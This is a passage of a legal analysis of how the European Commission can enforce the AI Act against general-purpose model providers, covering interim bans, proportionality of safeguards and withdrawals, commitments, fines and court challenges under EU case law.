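The Commission's simplest reply is that Article 5(3) adds no power. Article 93(1)(c) already allows it to request a model's withdrawal and sets no conditions of its own. Since Article 5(3) requires urgency and an apparent infringement, the Commission could present it as a limit on that power. The Act's recital on enforcement, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, also lists requests for measures "inter alia" as ways to enforce the rules, which suggests there may be others.

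One weakness in this reply is that Article 93 allows the Commission to "request", while Article 5(3) allows it to "order". In practice, the difference is small, because a provider that refuses a request can be fined. More seriously, the Act does not authorise implementing acts about Article 93. If Article 5(3) elaborates Article 93, the Commission has cited the wrong legal basis for it, and the Act does not provide a correct one.

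The Commission's other good reply comes from *Camera Care v Commission* (1980). Hasselblad, a Swedish camera maker, had stopped supplying a Belfast shop, and the shop asked the Commission to order Hasselblad to resume deliveries during an investigation. The competition regulation then in force did not mention interim measures, and Commission staff told the shop that they had no legal basis for such an order. The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that the power to order companies to end infringements included the power to take interim measures indispensable to making the final decision effective. Otherwise, a company could do irreparable damage before the Commission finished its inquiry.

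The Commission could make the same argument about AI. If a model is helping people to make weapons, a decision six months later may come too late. The argument would be strongest if the courts read Article 93(1)(c) narrowly and required a full evaluation before any withdrawal, since the Commission would then have no other way to act at once. If they read it broadly, the Commission can already make an urgent request and an implied power is not indispensable, so the Commission's two replies undermine each other.

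*Camera Care* is also limited as a precedent because the Court derived the interim power from a power to give binding orders that legislators had granted. Fining proceedings under the AI Act end with a fine or the closing of the case, and neither takes a model off the market. In *Ford* (1984), the Court annulled an interim order because it went beyond what the final decision in that case could have required. An interim ban under Article 5(3) would also go beyond the possible final decision unless the Commission connected it to Article 93.

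The Commission would also have to accept the conditions the Court attached to the implied power. The case had to be urgent, the measure had to be temporary and restricted to what the situation required, and the Commission had to respect the essential procedural safeguards of the competition regulation, including a hearing. *Camera Care* therefore weighs against an unlimited ban imposed without a hearing.

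A court would more likely than not find that Article 5(3) goes beyond what an implementing act can do. The text of the AI Act and the practice in other laws both favour the provider. Judges might hesitate to leave the Commission without an emergency power over dangerous models, but that concern is weaker if the Commission can use Article 93.

### The price of the wrong instrument

Meta and TikTok recently won cases because the Commission had put rules in the wrong kind of act. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay an annual supervision fee in proportion to their number of users. The Commission estimated those numbers using data from two outside firms and attached its method to each company's fee decision.

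In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court annulled TikTok's fee decision. The court accepted that the Commission could use a common method, but the law required the Commission to set out the detailed method in a delegated act, which the Parliament and the Council could have opposed. The Commission had instead attached the method to implementing decisions, avoiding that scrutiny. According to eucrim's *Case T-055/24*, the court faulted the decision on Facebook and Instagram for the same reason.

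Neither company got its money back straight away. The court kept the decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgment becomes final, so that the Commission could correct its mistake. It reasoned that the companies still owed a fee in principle, and that immediate refunds could leave the Commission without money for supervision. A Commission spokesperson, quoted by PYMNTS, called the ruling a "purely formal correction on the procedure".

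The Commission nevertheless appealed both judgments (MLex, *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission*, 2026). It filed the appeal in Meta's case on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. The appeals also gave the Commission more time, because the 12 months run only from a final judgment.

The fee cases show that judges will annul a decision because the Commission used the wrong legal instrument, even when they do not object to its substance. They are not direct precedents for Article 5(3), because the Digital Services Act expressly required a delegated act, whereas the AI Act does not provide for interim measures against models. That difference would make a defeat harder for the Commission to repair. The AI Act allows delegated acts on some subjects, such as the thresholds for systemic risk, but not on enforcement against model providers. The Commission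 would have to ask the legislators to amend the Act, which could take years.

A court would also find it harder to keep an unlawful ban in place than an unlawful fee. TikTok owed a fee regardless of which act set out the method for calculating it, but a provider has no duty to obey a ban that the Commission had no power to order. Still, the court in the sea-patrol case kept the rules in effect until new ones replaced them, even though the Council had lacked the power to adopt them. If a model was plainly dangerous, judges might likewise keep a ban in place for a few weeks so that the Commission could make a proper request under Article 93.

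### How a provider would raise the point

A provider can no longer ask the EU courts to annul Article 5(3) itself, because the deadline for a direct challenge to the Procedural Regulation passed in October 2026. Most providers would probably have lacked standing anyway, because the provision has no effect on a company until the Commission uses it.

Article 277 TFEU solves this problem through the plea of illegality. A company challenging a decision addressed to it can argue that the general rule behind the decision is unlawful, even if the deadline for attacking that rule has passed. A blocked provider would bring an annulment action against the interim decision and plead that Article 5(3) exceeds Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act and Article 291 TFEU. It could also ask for the decision to be suspended in the meantime. The president of the Court of First Instance suspended an interim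 order in a competition case in *IMS Health Inc. v Commission of the European Communities* (2001).

If the plea succeeded, the court would refuse to apply Article 5(3) in that case and annul the decision. The provision would formally remain in the regulation, but the Commission could hardly use it again. The court might also decide the case without ruling on the plea. When TikTok pleaded that parts of the Commission's delegated regulation on fees were illegal, the General Court annulled the fee decision on another ground and did not rule on those pleas. A provider that was wrongly denied a hearing could win in the same way, and Article 5(3) would still apply to other companies.

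The Commission can make the plea less useful by also citing Article 93(1)(c) in the order. If the order met that article's conditions, it could stand even if the court rejected Article 5(3) as a legal basis. The Commission would have to cite both articles from the start, because it normally cannot add a new legal basis once the case is in court.

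## How far does proportionality limit what the Commission may demand?

The Commission's demands must be proportionate even where it has the power to make them. If tests suggest that a model is dangerous, proportionality will rarely stop the Commission from demanding some action. The principle is more useful to a provider that can propose a milder measure that would work equally well, or show that the Commission never considered the burden of withdrawing the model. It will give very little help to a provider that regrets a commitment it offered voluntarily.

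### The test and where it comes from

The Court of Justice gave the standard statement of the three-part proportionality test in *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1990), usually called *Fedesa*. A measure must be suitable and necessary, and its disadvantages must not be disproportionate to its aims. The case concerned an EU ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals.

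Proportionality binds the Commission through Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, under which EU action may not exceed what is necessary to achieve the Treaties' objectives. A company can also invoke the Charter, which recognises the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16) and protects property, including intellectual property (Article 17). Under Article 52(1), any limit on these rights must be provided for by law, respect their essence and be proportionate. A provider challenging an interim ban would rely on the words "provided for by law", since the AI Act does not mention such bans.

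In a passage that Lexploria reproduces, the Court of Justice accepted that the rights to property and trade may be restricted in the general interest, unless the restriction is a "disproportionate and intolerable interference" that impairs the very substance of the right. A developer that had to withdraw one model from the EU would struggle to show such interference, because it could still sell its other models there and the same model elsewhere.

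Article 93 of the AI Act requires measures to be "necessary and appropriate" but does not mention weighing their burdens against their benefits. Article 101, on fines, explicitly mentions proportionality twice. This difference should matter little, because the general principle of proportionality applies to both articles.

### Why the test is often weak

In *Fedesa*, the animal health industry argued that the hormone ban was unworkable and would create a black market, that advice to consumers would have been enough, and that traders would lose a lot of money. The Court of Justice rejected all three arguments. It asked only whether the ban was "manifestly inappropriate", because the Council had to make political choices about agriculture. It also held that the ban's aims were important enough to justify substantial losses for some traders.

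The Commission would cite *Fedesa* to defend a withdrawal request, but that case concerned legislation for a whole industry. An Article 93 request applies existing law to one company, which gives judges less reason to defer to political choices. The provider could also point out that legislators put the word "necessary" in Article 93.

Even so, the EU courts might not apply a much stricter test. According to *Proportionality in EU Law* (2017), they usually ask whether an EU measure is manifestly disproportionate, while they normally ask whether a member state could have used a less restrictive measure. A national ban on a chatbot could therefore face a stricter test than a Commission request to withdraw the model behind it. Max-EuP's *Principle of Proportionality* (2012) records criticism, dating from the 1990s, that the EU courts neglect the final step of weighing a measure's benefits against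 its burdens and protect individual rights too weakly.

### Acting before the science is settled

The precautionary principle also helps the Commission, because it allows an authority to act while scientists still disagree about a risk. In *Pfizer* (2002), the Court of First Instance upheld a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to promote growth. Scientists were uncertain whether resistance to the drug could spread from animals to humans. The court held that the EU could not act on mere conjecture but did not have to wait for proof of the danger.

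Bayer lost a similar case over insecticides that the Commission had restricted in 2013 to protect bees. On appeal, the Court of Justice held that the Commission needed only "solid and convincing evidence" that raised reasonable doubt about whether the insecticides still met the approval criteria. The Commission did not need an exhaustive risk assessment, and it did not have to wait for studies already under way or give Bayer time to fill gaps in the data.

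Under Article 93(1)(b), the Commission may request a safeguard only where there is "serious and substantiated concern". This condition probably does not require much stronger evidence than *Pfizer* does, since a concern is less than proof and "substantiated", like the *Pfizer* test, excludes conjecture. But the concern must arise from an evaluation of the model, so an alarming academic paper would not be enough by itself.

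The larger difference may be the burden of proof. The pesticide law behind the *Bayer* judgment is based on precaution and requires the manufacturer to show that its product deserves approval. Once the Commission had raised a reasonable doubt, Bayer had to dispel it. A general-purpose model needs no approval before it goes on sale, and neither Article 92 nor Article 93 mentions precaution.

The Commission could reply that Article 55 makes providers responsible for assessing systemic risks, and that the Code's safety chapter recognises the importance of precaution. A court would probably let the Commission act under uncertainty, but would have less reason to require the provider to prove that its model is safe.

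Suppose the AI Office runs a trial in which 6 of 20 novices complete a mock pathogen-design task with a model's help, compared with 2 of 20 who have only a search engine. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about 12% of the time. The trial therefore does not prove that the model helps, but the Commission could probably request a filter based on this result, especially if other tests also suggested that the model helps. The Commission would have more trouble defending a demand to withdraw the model if it could run a larger trial within a few weeks and a temporary filter would contain the risk in the meantime.

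The precautionary principle can also limit what the Commission may do. In May 2018, on the day Bayer lost its first case, BASF won most of a parallel case about another insecticide, fipronil. The General Court of the European Union's *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018) explains that the Commission had breached the principle by not comparing the consequences of acting with those of doing nothing. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* treats the principle as an inner limit on the discretion of EU institutions, and BASF's case is a good example.

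For an AI model, this assessment would have to cover more than the provider's revenue. If the Commission wanted to withdraw a model because criminals could use it to attack software, it would have to consider the companies that use the model to find and fix security flaws. It could still withdraw the model, since the General Court of the European Union also confirmed that safety takes precedence over economic interests. A careful Commission can carry out this assessment without much difficulty, so BASF's victory is most useful for challenging a rushed decision, and it came nearly five years after the restrictions.

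### From a new framework to a recall

A request to revise a safety framework does not suit the aim of making the current model safer if the revision only adds a rule about future releases. The request looks like the mildest measure, since rewriting a document might take a few weeks of staff time, but the rule could cost the company far more than a filter on the current model if it delayed the next model by three months.

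The Commission should also be careful about dictating the text. In *Automec* (1992), an Italian car dealer wanted the Commission to make BMW resume supplying it. The Court of First Instance held that if there were several lawful ways to end an infringement of the cartel rules, the Commission could not impose its own choice among them. By analogy, the Commission might be able to ask for a measurable stopping point but would have trouble insisting on a particular number.

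Safeguards such as filters are easier to defend because they target the danger and leave the rest of the product alone. Disputes will usually be about whether a less burdensome alternative would work as well. Suppose the Commission wants a filter that blocks 95% of dangerous biology questions but also refuses some legitimate ones, and the provider proposes instead to answer advanced questions only for researchers whose identity it has checked. The Commission should accept the proposal if it would stop the same share of dangerous questions and be less burdensome, but can reject it as less effective if it would stop only 80%.

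Whether a measure is proportionate therefore depends largely on how the Commission defines its aim. Several measures might reduce a risk to an acceptable level, while perhaps only withdrawing the model would eliminate it. A provider should press the Commission on its definition during the hearing, because if the aim is strict enough, the provider will have no milder alternative to propose.

Limits on access burden a provider more than a filter does, but less than exclusion from the market. The Commission could ask a provider to stop accepting new customers, reserve a dangerous function for vetted users or switch it off. Such limits make most sense when only some users or uses are dangerous. They would be hard to justify if a filter had already solved the problem, and too weak if vetted users could easily pass the dangerous function on to others.

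Before it requests a full withdrawal or recall, the Commission should have to explain why no less onerous measure would be enough. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the Market Surveillance Regulation, makes this explicit for products. Under Article 19, authorities must withdraw or recall a product that presents a serious risk "where there is no other effective means available" to eliminate it, and they may also prohibit its sale. Article 94 of the AI Act does not carry over this rule, but the general duty to choose the least onerous effective measure leads to much the same result.

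Article 19 also states that the availability of safer products is not a reason to consider a product a serious risk. If courts reasoned similarly about AI, the Commission could not demand that a company withdraw its model just because a rival's was safer.

A provider might object that withdrawal from the EU would do little to reduce a worldwide danger, because someone planning an attack could use the model from another country. This resembles the black-market argument that failed in *Fedesa*. The Commission would need to show only that withdrawal made a real contribution to safety in the EU. Its case would be stronger if it reduced the harm to existing customers, for instance by stopping new sales at once but giving hospitals two months to switch to another model. It could allow such a delay only if the danger were not immediate.

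### Models that nobody can recall

A recall makes least sense for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, because the provider cannot retrieve the copies. Article 93 makes no exception for such models, but a recall request could not achieve its aim, and a fine for failing to do the impossible would be very hard to defend.

The Commission could ask the provider for less, such as removing its own download page, no longer running the model for customers, warning businesses that use it, and asking hosting sites to delete their copies. The Commission could not use Article 93 to order an independent hosting site to delete its copies, because the article covers only providers. The provider's steps would not stop a determined person who already knew where to find a copy, but they could slow the model's spread.

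Whether removing the free download was worth the burden would depend on timing. Removing it an hour after release might prevent most copies, but a year later it might achieve almost nothing. The burden on the provider might also be light if it earned little from the free version, though its customers could lose updates and technical support.

The best time to act on an open-weight model is before the provider publishes it, because the release cannot be reversed. A month's delay sets the provider back by only a month, whereas a dangerous model could remain available permanently. On proportionality alone, the Commission could therefore justify asking for more testing before an open release than before a release on the provider's own servers. However, it may lack the legal power to do so, because it is unclear how far Article 93 covers a model that is not yet on the market.

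### Access to weights and source code

Proportionality also limits what the Commission can demand during an investigation. The European Commission's Procedural Regulation allows the Commission to request access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, and to request the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. A decision requesting access must specify the technical means, components and conditions, partly to ensure proportionality, according to a recital.

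The Commission's access must suit the objectives of its evaluation, so the right level depends on what it wants to find out. To learn whether a chatbot answers questions about pathogens, it can usually send the questions through the ordinary API. To learn whether someone who stole the model could remove its safeguards by retraining it, the Commission may need access to the weights. Source code might show whether the company had installed a filter that it claimed to use. If the Commission requested all three kinds of access just to test the chatbot's answers about pathogens, the company could challenge the request as disproportionate.

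Evaluators could access the weights on the provider's computers, where they could run and modify the model but not take it away. A leaked copy could not be recalled, so the Commission should have a good reason for refusing a provider's offer of such access. It might object that the provider could watch the tests, but it can have logging switched off to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

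The EU courts have been fairly tolerant of broad demands for information. In 2020 the Commission ordered Meta to hand over documents from three managers that contained certain phrases, and threatened a fine of €8 million a day. The phrases included "big question", "for free" and "shut down", according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission over request* (2023). In its grounds of appeal, published by EUR-Lex, Meta argued that such terms were bound to capture mostly irrelevant documents.

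The General Court dismissed Meta's case because Meta had not shown that the Commission's request went beyond what was necessary (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission*, 2023). In February 2026, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos advised the Court of Justice to reject Meta's appeals in this case and a related one. He argued that judges cannot assess necessity by numbers alone and that the Commission need not show in advance that each document is relevant (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms*, 2026). His opinion is not binding, though judges usually follow such advice (Foo, *EU court adviser rejects Meta's fight against EU antitrust demands*, 2026). As of early December 2026, no ruling by the Court of Justice was publicly known.

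Meta did win one concession. After it went to court, the Commission amended its decisions and set up a virtual data room to control access to documents containing sensitive personal data. This suggests that an AI developer will probably have more success arguing about how evaluators see its weights than about whether they may see them at all.

The Commission must still explain what it is looking for. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a demand for information because the Commission had described the suspected infringement too vaguely. A demand for a company's model weights "to assess compliance with the AI Act", with no further explanation, would be open to the same objection.

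### Commitments

A provider has the least protection against disproportionate terms when it proposes them itself as commitments under Article 93(3). The leading competition law case on similar commitments was about the diamond trade.

De Beers bought rough diamonds from Alrosa, a Russian producer, and the two companies had agreed on sales of $800 million a year. When the Commission objected, they offered to reduce sales to $275 million by 2010, but the Commission did not accept. De Beers alone then offered to stop buying from Alrosa altogether from 2009, and the Commission made that promise binding. Alrosa sued, and the General Court annulled the decision because it considered a complete ban manifestly disproportionate. The Court of Justice reversed that judgment (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court*, 2010).

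In *European Commission v Alrosa Company Ltd* (2010), the Court of Justice held that the Commission had only to check that the commitments the companies offered addressed its concerns, and that they had not offered less onerous ones that also did so adequately. The Commission did not have to look for less onerous alternatives itself. A company that offers commitments knowingly accepts that they may go further than what the Commission could have imposed. In return, it avoids a finding of infringement and a possible fine. The courts intervene only if the Commission's assessment is manifestly wrong.

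Cengiz (2011) argues that this approach is too deferential and provides too little protection against misuse of power. Cavicchi concludes that avoiding bad commitment decisions depends more on the Commission's self-restraint than on the courts. These criticisms could apply even more strongly to AI, since a provider that offers a "voluntary" safeguard may do so to avoid losing the EU market. But De Beers was under pressure too, and a court would probably follow *Alrosa*.

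In competition law, the Commission must first express its concerns in a preliminary assessment, and judges can compare the commitments with those concerns. Article 93(3) does not require such a document, so a provider should ask for the concerns in writing, offer the mildest measure that would meet them, and include an end date or a review after new tests. If it offers to close a service when a filter would have been enough, it cannot expect a court to release it from that commitment later.

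Customers may have better arguments against a commitment than the provider that offered it, because they did not agree to it. In *Groupe Canal+* (2020), Paramount had promised the Commission not to honour clauses that restricted where broadcasters could show its films. The Court of Justice annulled the decision that made this promise binding, because it disproportionately affected the contractual rights of Canal+, a French broadcaster. If an AI provider promised to cut off a function that a start-up had paid for under a long contract, the start-up could rely on this judgment. However, the danger posed by the function would probably weigh more heavily against the start-up than the Commission's concerns about film licences did against Canal+.

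It is also unclear whether the Commission could fine a provider just for breaking a commitment. Article 101 covers failure to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", but a commitment is an offer from the provider. Competition law expressly allows fines for broken commitments. Under the AI Act, the Commission would be safer fining the underlying infringement, or formally requesting the same safeguard and fining the provider if it refuses.

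### How large can a fine be?

The maximum fine for a large provider is 3% of worldwide turnover, so it can rise quickly if the company is growing. The European Commission's text of Article 101 refers to turnover in the "preceding financial year". If that means the year before the fining decision, as it does in competition law, a developer whose turnover rose from €8 billion to €20 billion during a one-year investigation would face a maximum fine of €600 million instead of €240 million. It is less clear whose turnover counts. Article 101 refers to the provider, while competition law uses the turnover of the whole economic unit, which can include a parent company. For a small AI subsidiary of a large technology group, including the parent could raise the maximum by billions of euros.

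When setting a fine within the limit, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as proportionality. It must also take account of commitments made under Article 93(3) and in codes of practice. A signatory could ask for a lower fine on that basis, but its claim would be weak if the infringement consisted of breaking that same commitment.

Proportionality matters more under the AI Act than in competition law because the Act sets the same maximum fine, 3% of turnover, for an infringement and for a misleading answer to an information request. In competition law, the maximums are 10% and 1% respectively. A provider that carelessly gave the wrong date for a safety test should pay far less than one that ignored a serious biological risk, but only the general factors in Article 101 ensure this.

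For providers with turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, which is 30% of a year's turnover for a company with turnover of €50 million. When national authorities fine small companies under Article 99, the limit is the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount, but Article 101 contains no such rule. A small provider would therefore have to rely on proportionality to avoid a ruinous fine.

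The Act also does not specify whether the limit on fines applies to each infringement or to all infringements together. If a company with turnover of €20 billion ignored a biological risk and then refused a request to fix it, the Commission might try to impose two fines of up to €600 million each. The company would argue that both concerned the same danger, and judges could reduce the total if they agreed. Judges cannot rewrite an Article 93 request, however, so a provider that thinks the Commission has asked for too much must persuade them to annul it.

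## Which decisions can be challenged in court, and do they stay in force meanwhile?

A provider can probably challenge any Commission act that imposes a new legal obligation on it, including an Article 93 request, but it normally has to comply while the case is pending. A typical case in the General Court takes about two years. In 2025 the court dealt with 39 applications for interim relief and granted one, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the General Court* (2026). If a provider withdraws a model and later wins its case, there may no longer be any demand for the model.

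### Acts that change a company's legal position

The test for whether a company can challenge an act comes from *International Business Machines Corporation v Commission of the European Communities* (1981). After investigating IBM's computer sales practices for years, the Commission opened formal proceedings in December 1980 and sent the company a statement of objections, the competition-law equivalent of preliminary findings. IBM asked the Court of Justice to annul both.

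The Court held that a company can challenge a measure only if the measure has binding legal effects that distinctly change the company's legal position. Where a procedure has several stages, the company must normally wait for the Commission's final position. IBM lost because the statement of objections did not compel it to change how it did business. The statement may have shown IBM that it faced a real risk of a fine, but the Court considered that a factual consequence, not a legal one.

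Applied to the AI Act, the test gives these results:

| Commission act | Can the provider sue? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Information request, Article 91 | Probably | The provider must answer or risk a fine |
| Decision demanding access to a model, Article 92 | Yes | It sets a binding deadline |
| Opening of fining proceedings | No | It only prepares a later decision |
| Preliminary findings | No | They only prepare a later decision |
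| Article 93 request | Almost certainly | It creates a new duty, backed by a fine |
| Interim measures | Yes | They bind the provider at once |
| Decision making commitments binding | Yes | It turns a promise into a duty |
| Fine | Yes | It is the final decision |

It is hard to tell whether the Commission's information requests under the AI Act can be challenged in court. In competition law, a company can ignore a simple request without risking a fine, so it has nothing to challenge. If the Commission asks by formal decision, the company must answer but can also go to court, as Meta did over the search terms. The AI Act has only one kind of request. Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so.

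The Commission could object that its request only has to mention fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and so resembles a simple request in competition law. A court would more likely follow Article 101, because a provider that doesn't answer risks a fine under it.

A provider cannot challenge preliminary findings even if they contain obvious mistakes, but it can raise them later when challenging the fine. The same applies if the Commission refuses to show it part of the file. In *Cimenteries CBR SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1992), cement companies tried to challenge such a refusal immediately, and the Court of First Instance rejected the case as premature.

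A decision to disclose a provider's secrets to others is different, because no later judgment can make them secret again. In *AKZO Chemie* (1986), the Court of Justice let a company challenge a decision to give its confidential documents to a complainant. A provider could bring a similar challenge under the AI Act, though the Procedural Regulation guarantees it only a week between learning of the decision and the disclosure.

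A provider can challenge interim measures immediately, and may have good reason to do so before the investigation ends, since they can last for years. In a competition case about AI assistants on WhatsApp, the Commission ordered Meta to restore the assistants' earlier access for up to three years, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

A provider can formally challenge a decision that makes its own commitments binding, but it would have to explain why it offered them. This helps explain why Alrosa and Canal+, which brought the leading cases on commitments, were each objecting to another company's commitments.

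### Is an Article 93 "request" binding?

The Commission could argue that requests under Article 93 are not binding and so cannot be challenged. Article 263 TFEU does not allow actions against recommendations, and "request" sounds a lot like one. Article 93 also makes commitments binding "by decision", while its paragraph on requests does not mention a decision. If requests were not binding, a provider could go to court only after the Commission had fined it for refusing one.

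This argument would probably fail, because the Court of Justice looks at a measure's substance. It held in *IBM* that an act's form is, in principle, immaterial. In *Air France v Commission of the European Communities* (1994), the Court of First Instance even let Air France challenge a Commission spokesman's statement that a rival's takeover fell outside EU merger control.

Suppose the Commission asks a provider that has met all its duties under Article 55 to install a filter by 30 April. The Commission cannot fine the provider for having no filter before the deadline, but from 1 May it can do so under Article 101(1)(c) if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The request alone has changed the provider's legal position. The statement of objections sent to IBM did not change IBM's legal position in this way, because any fine would have punished conduct that competition law already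 prohibited.

The closest precedent is *Cimenteries CBR Cementbedrijven NV and others v Commission of the EEC* (1967). Cement makers had notified the Commission of an agreement between them, and the notification protected them from fines. The Commission then sent them a letter saying that the protection would end. The Court of Justice treated the letter as a decision they could challenge.

When the Commission later argued against IBM, it distinguished that letter from a statement of objections. It told the Court that a statement of objections did not make a company choose between substantially changing its conduct and risking a fine. A provider could use this argument against the Commission, because an Article 93 request does make it face that choice. Article 94 also helps the provider, because it requires the Commission to explain which remedies are available, which would make little sense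 if there were none.

A court would almost certainly hear a challenge to a formal Article 93 request. It would not hear a challenge to a letter that only invited the provider to discuss a filter during a structured dialogue, because the provider could decline without breaking any duty.

If a request is a binding decision, it becomes final once the deadline for challenging it passes. A provider that ignored the request and argued only after being fined that the filter was unnecessary would probably be too late. The provider could not rely on the plea of illegality either, because the request is not a general rule. The safe course is to challenge the request itself in court, even if the provider's lawyers doubt that it is binding.

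### Who can sue, and by when?

The company to which the Commission addresses a decision can challenge it if the decision is binding and the company has an interest in the result. Anyone else must normally show that the decision concerns them directly and individually. The requirement of individual concern is very strict. In *Plaumann* (1963), a German importer of clementines challenged a Commission decision about the customs duty on them. The Court of Justice rejected the case because anyone could import clementines, so the decision did not single the importer out.

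A start-up that builds its product on a popular model has much the same problem, since anyone can build on that model. It would have a better chance if the decision specifically affected one of its existing contracts, as in the Canal+ case.

Rivals sometimes succeed, as Air France did. A rival might try to challenge a decision accepting weak commitments, but it would have to explain how the decision affected its own position in particular, and being more worried about safety would not be enough.

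A company that builds on a model and complains to the Commission under Article 89(2) is in a somewhat better position, because it could probably sue if the Commission formally rejected its complaint. This is by analogy with *Case T-64/89* (1990), an earlier case in Automec's dispute over BMW cars, where the Court of First Instance distinguished the Commission's preliminary comments on a complaint from its final rejection, which a complainant can challenge.

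Campaign groups are in the weakest position to sue. In *Greenpeace* (1998), the Court of Justice refused to hear Greenpeace and local residents who objected to EU funding for power stations in the Canary Islands. The groups that urged the Commission in November 2026 to use its full powers probably could not sue it for declining to do so.

Outsiders can sometimes join a case that someone else has brought. Under settled case law, a representative professional association may intervene if the case raises questions of principle that could affect its members' interests. The EU's General Court cited this rule in an order in *Amazon Services Europe v Commission*, where a trade association had asked to support Amazon. CCIA Europe could use the rule to support a provider, but a campaign group would find it harder to show its own interest in the result.

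The two-month limit for an addressee runs from the day it receives the decision. The court's rules add ten days for distance, wherever the company is based. Pinsent Masons gives the same total, two months and ten days, for an appeal against an interim ruling. If a provider receives a request on 22 March 2027, the two months end on 22 May and the extra ten days move the deadline to 1 June. The first information requests under the AI Act went out in late August 2026, so the deadline for challenging them has passed. For a request received on 24 August, it was 3 November.

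Lawyers tend to use all the time they have to bring a case. Amazon, for example, sued on 5 July 2023 over a decision dated 25 April, exactly two months and ten days earlier. A provider that wants urgent relief has reason to file sooner, because a judge may doubt the urgency if it waited ten weeks.

Article 263 allows four grounds for annulment:

- The Commission lacked the power to act. A provider would use this ground against an interim ban under Article 5(3).
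- It broke an essential procedural requirement, for example by giving inadequate reasons.
- It infringed the Treaties or another rule of EU law. This is the broadest ground and covers misreading Article 93, demanding something disproportionate or getting the facts wrong, although how closely judges will check technical facts is a separate question.
- It misused its powers, for instance by withdrawing an American model to help a European competitor. This is very hard to prove.

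The General Court usually hears a case with three or five judges. Apple lost its challenges there under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026 but could still appeal on points of law, according to South China Morning Post's *Apple loses challenges against EU rules to curb Big Tech* (2026). If the Court of Justice sets a judgment aside, it can decide the case itself or send it back to the General Court.

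### Obeying while the case is pending

Under Article 278 TFEU, a lawsuit does not suspend the decision it challenges, because EU law presumes that the institutions act lawfully until a court rules otherwise.

Whether a decision stays in force during a court challenge matters much less for a fine than for a withdrawal. In competition cases, the Commission normally accepts a bank guarantee instead of payment while the case is pending, and a company that wins after paying gets its money back with interest. The European Commission's Procedural Regulation also allows for postponed payment, since it suspends the limitation period for collecting a fine while the provider has time to pay. But posting a guarantee does not let a provider keep selling a model that the Commission wants withdrawn.

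To avoid complying while its case is pending, the provider must ask the president of the General Court for interim relief. *Bytedance Ltd v European Commission* (2024) sets out the conditions. The provider needs a prima facie case, meaning that its arguments look serious on first examination. The matter must also be urgent, meaning that the provider would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. The judge also weighs the provider's interest in a suspension against the interest in applying the decision immediately. An application fails if it doesn't show both a prima facie case and urgency.

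Most companies fail to show urgency because the harm they claim is financial. Judges normally regard financial loss as reparable, since the company can claim damages if it wins. They make exceptions if the company might not survive until the judgment, if it would lose a substantial market share, or if nobody could quantify the loss. The company must support its claim with detailed documents.

Strong legal arguments are not enough to have a measure suspended if the applicant cannot show urgency. Poland asked the Court of Justice to suspend a trade agreement with the Mercosur countries, arguing that the way the Council had approved it justified suspension. More than four months later, the Vice-President of the Court refused because Poland had not sufficiently shown serious and irreparable damage (Court of Justice of the EU, *Order of the Vice-President of the Court in Case C-460/26 R*, 2026).

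### How ByteDance and Amazon fared

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sued after the Commission designated it a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act in September 2023. It wanted two kinds of obligation suspended. One required it to describe how TikTok profiles consumers, which ByteDance said would reveal its secrets. The other restricted how it could combine users' data across services, which ByteDance said would prevent it from entering a new market in time.

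The president of the General Court rejected both arguments in February 2024. The full description went to the Commission and a data protection body, whose staff have a duty of secrecy, and ByteDance could leave business secrets out of the public summary. The loss from the data rules was financial and hypothetical, and ByteDance had provided almost no figures from its accounts. It also claimed that nobody could quantify the harm, although it had submitted an estimate.

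Amazon initially had more success. The Digital Services Act required it to publish a searchable archive of the advertisements on its shopping site, including whom they targeted and how many people they reached. In September 2023, the president of the General Court suspended the duty to publish the archive but still required Amazon to compile it. The Commission appealed, and in *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (2024) the Vice-President of the Court of Justice set the suspension aside because the president had relied on a submission from Amazon without letting the Commission respond. This breached the Commission's right to be heard, a right that providers will want to use against the Commission.

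The Vice-President then decided Amazon's application himself. He accepted that Amazon had a prima facie case, because the legal issues were complex and unsettled. He also accepted that publishing the archive would probably cause irreparable harm, since nobody could trace everyone who had read the information or calculate Amazon's losses.

Amazon still lost when he weighed the interests. Advertising produced only 7% of its revenue, and Amazon had not shown that its existence or long-term development was under threat. A later annulment would still help Amazon, because it could then stop publishing new information. A suspension could delay the protection of users for years and treat Amazon more favourably than other large platforms.

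An AI provider challenging a withdrawal could easily show a prima facie case, because no court has yet decided what the Commission must prove under Article 93(1)(c). That question is at least as open as the one Amazon raised.

Urgency would be harder to show. Google could hardly claim that losing EU sales of one model threatened its survival, and judges consider the size of the whole group. A smaller developer might make that claim convincingly if it depended on the model. A provider that argued it would lose market share would have to show a structural or legal obstacle to winning it back. Amazon's expert had suggested that sellers who left might get used to another platform, but the Vice-President wanted evidence that this was likely. Three-year contracts that customers had signed with a rival would be better evidence.

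The provider's most promising argument for suspension is that its model will be obsolete before the judgment. Amazon could benefit from a late annulment because it would still be running new advertisements, but a provider could not sell an obsolete model to customers who had needed it a year earlier. The Commission would reply that lost sales are still only financial harm.

Even a provider that proved irreparable harm could lose at the last stage. In 1996 the Court of Justice refused to suspend the ban on British beef exports during the BSE crisis, because the danger to public health outweighed the damage to the industry. A judge would probably reason similarly about a model that seemed to help people make biological weapons.

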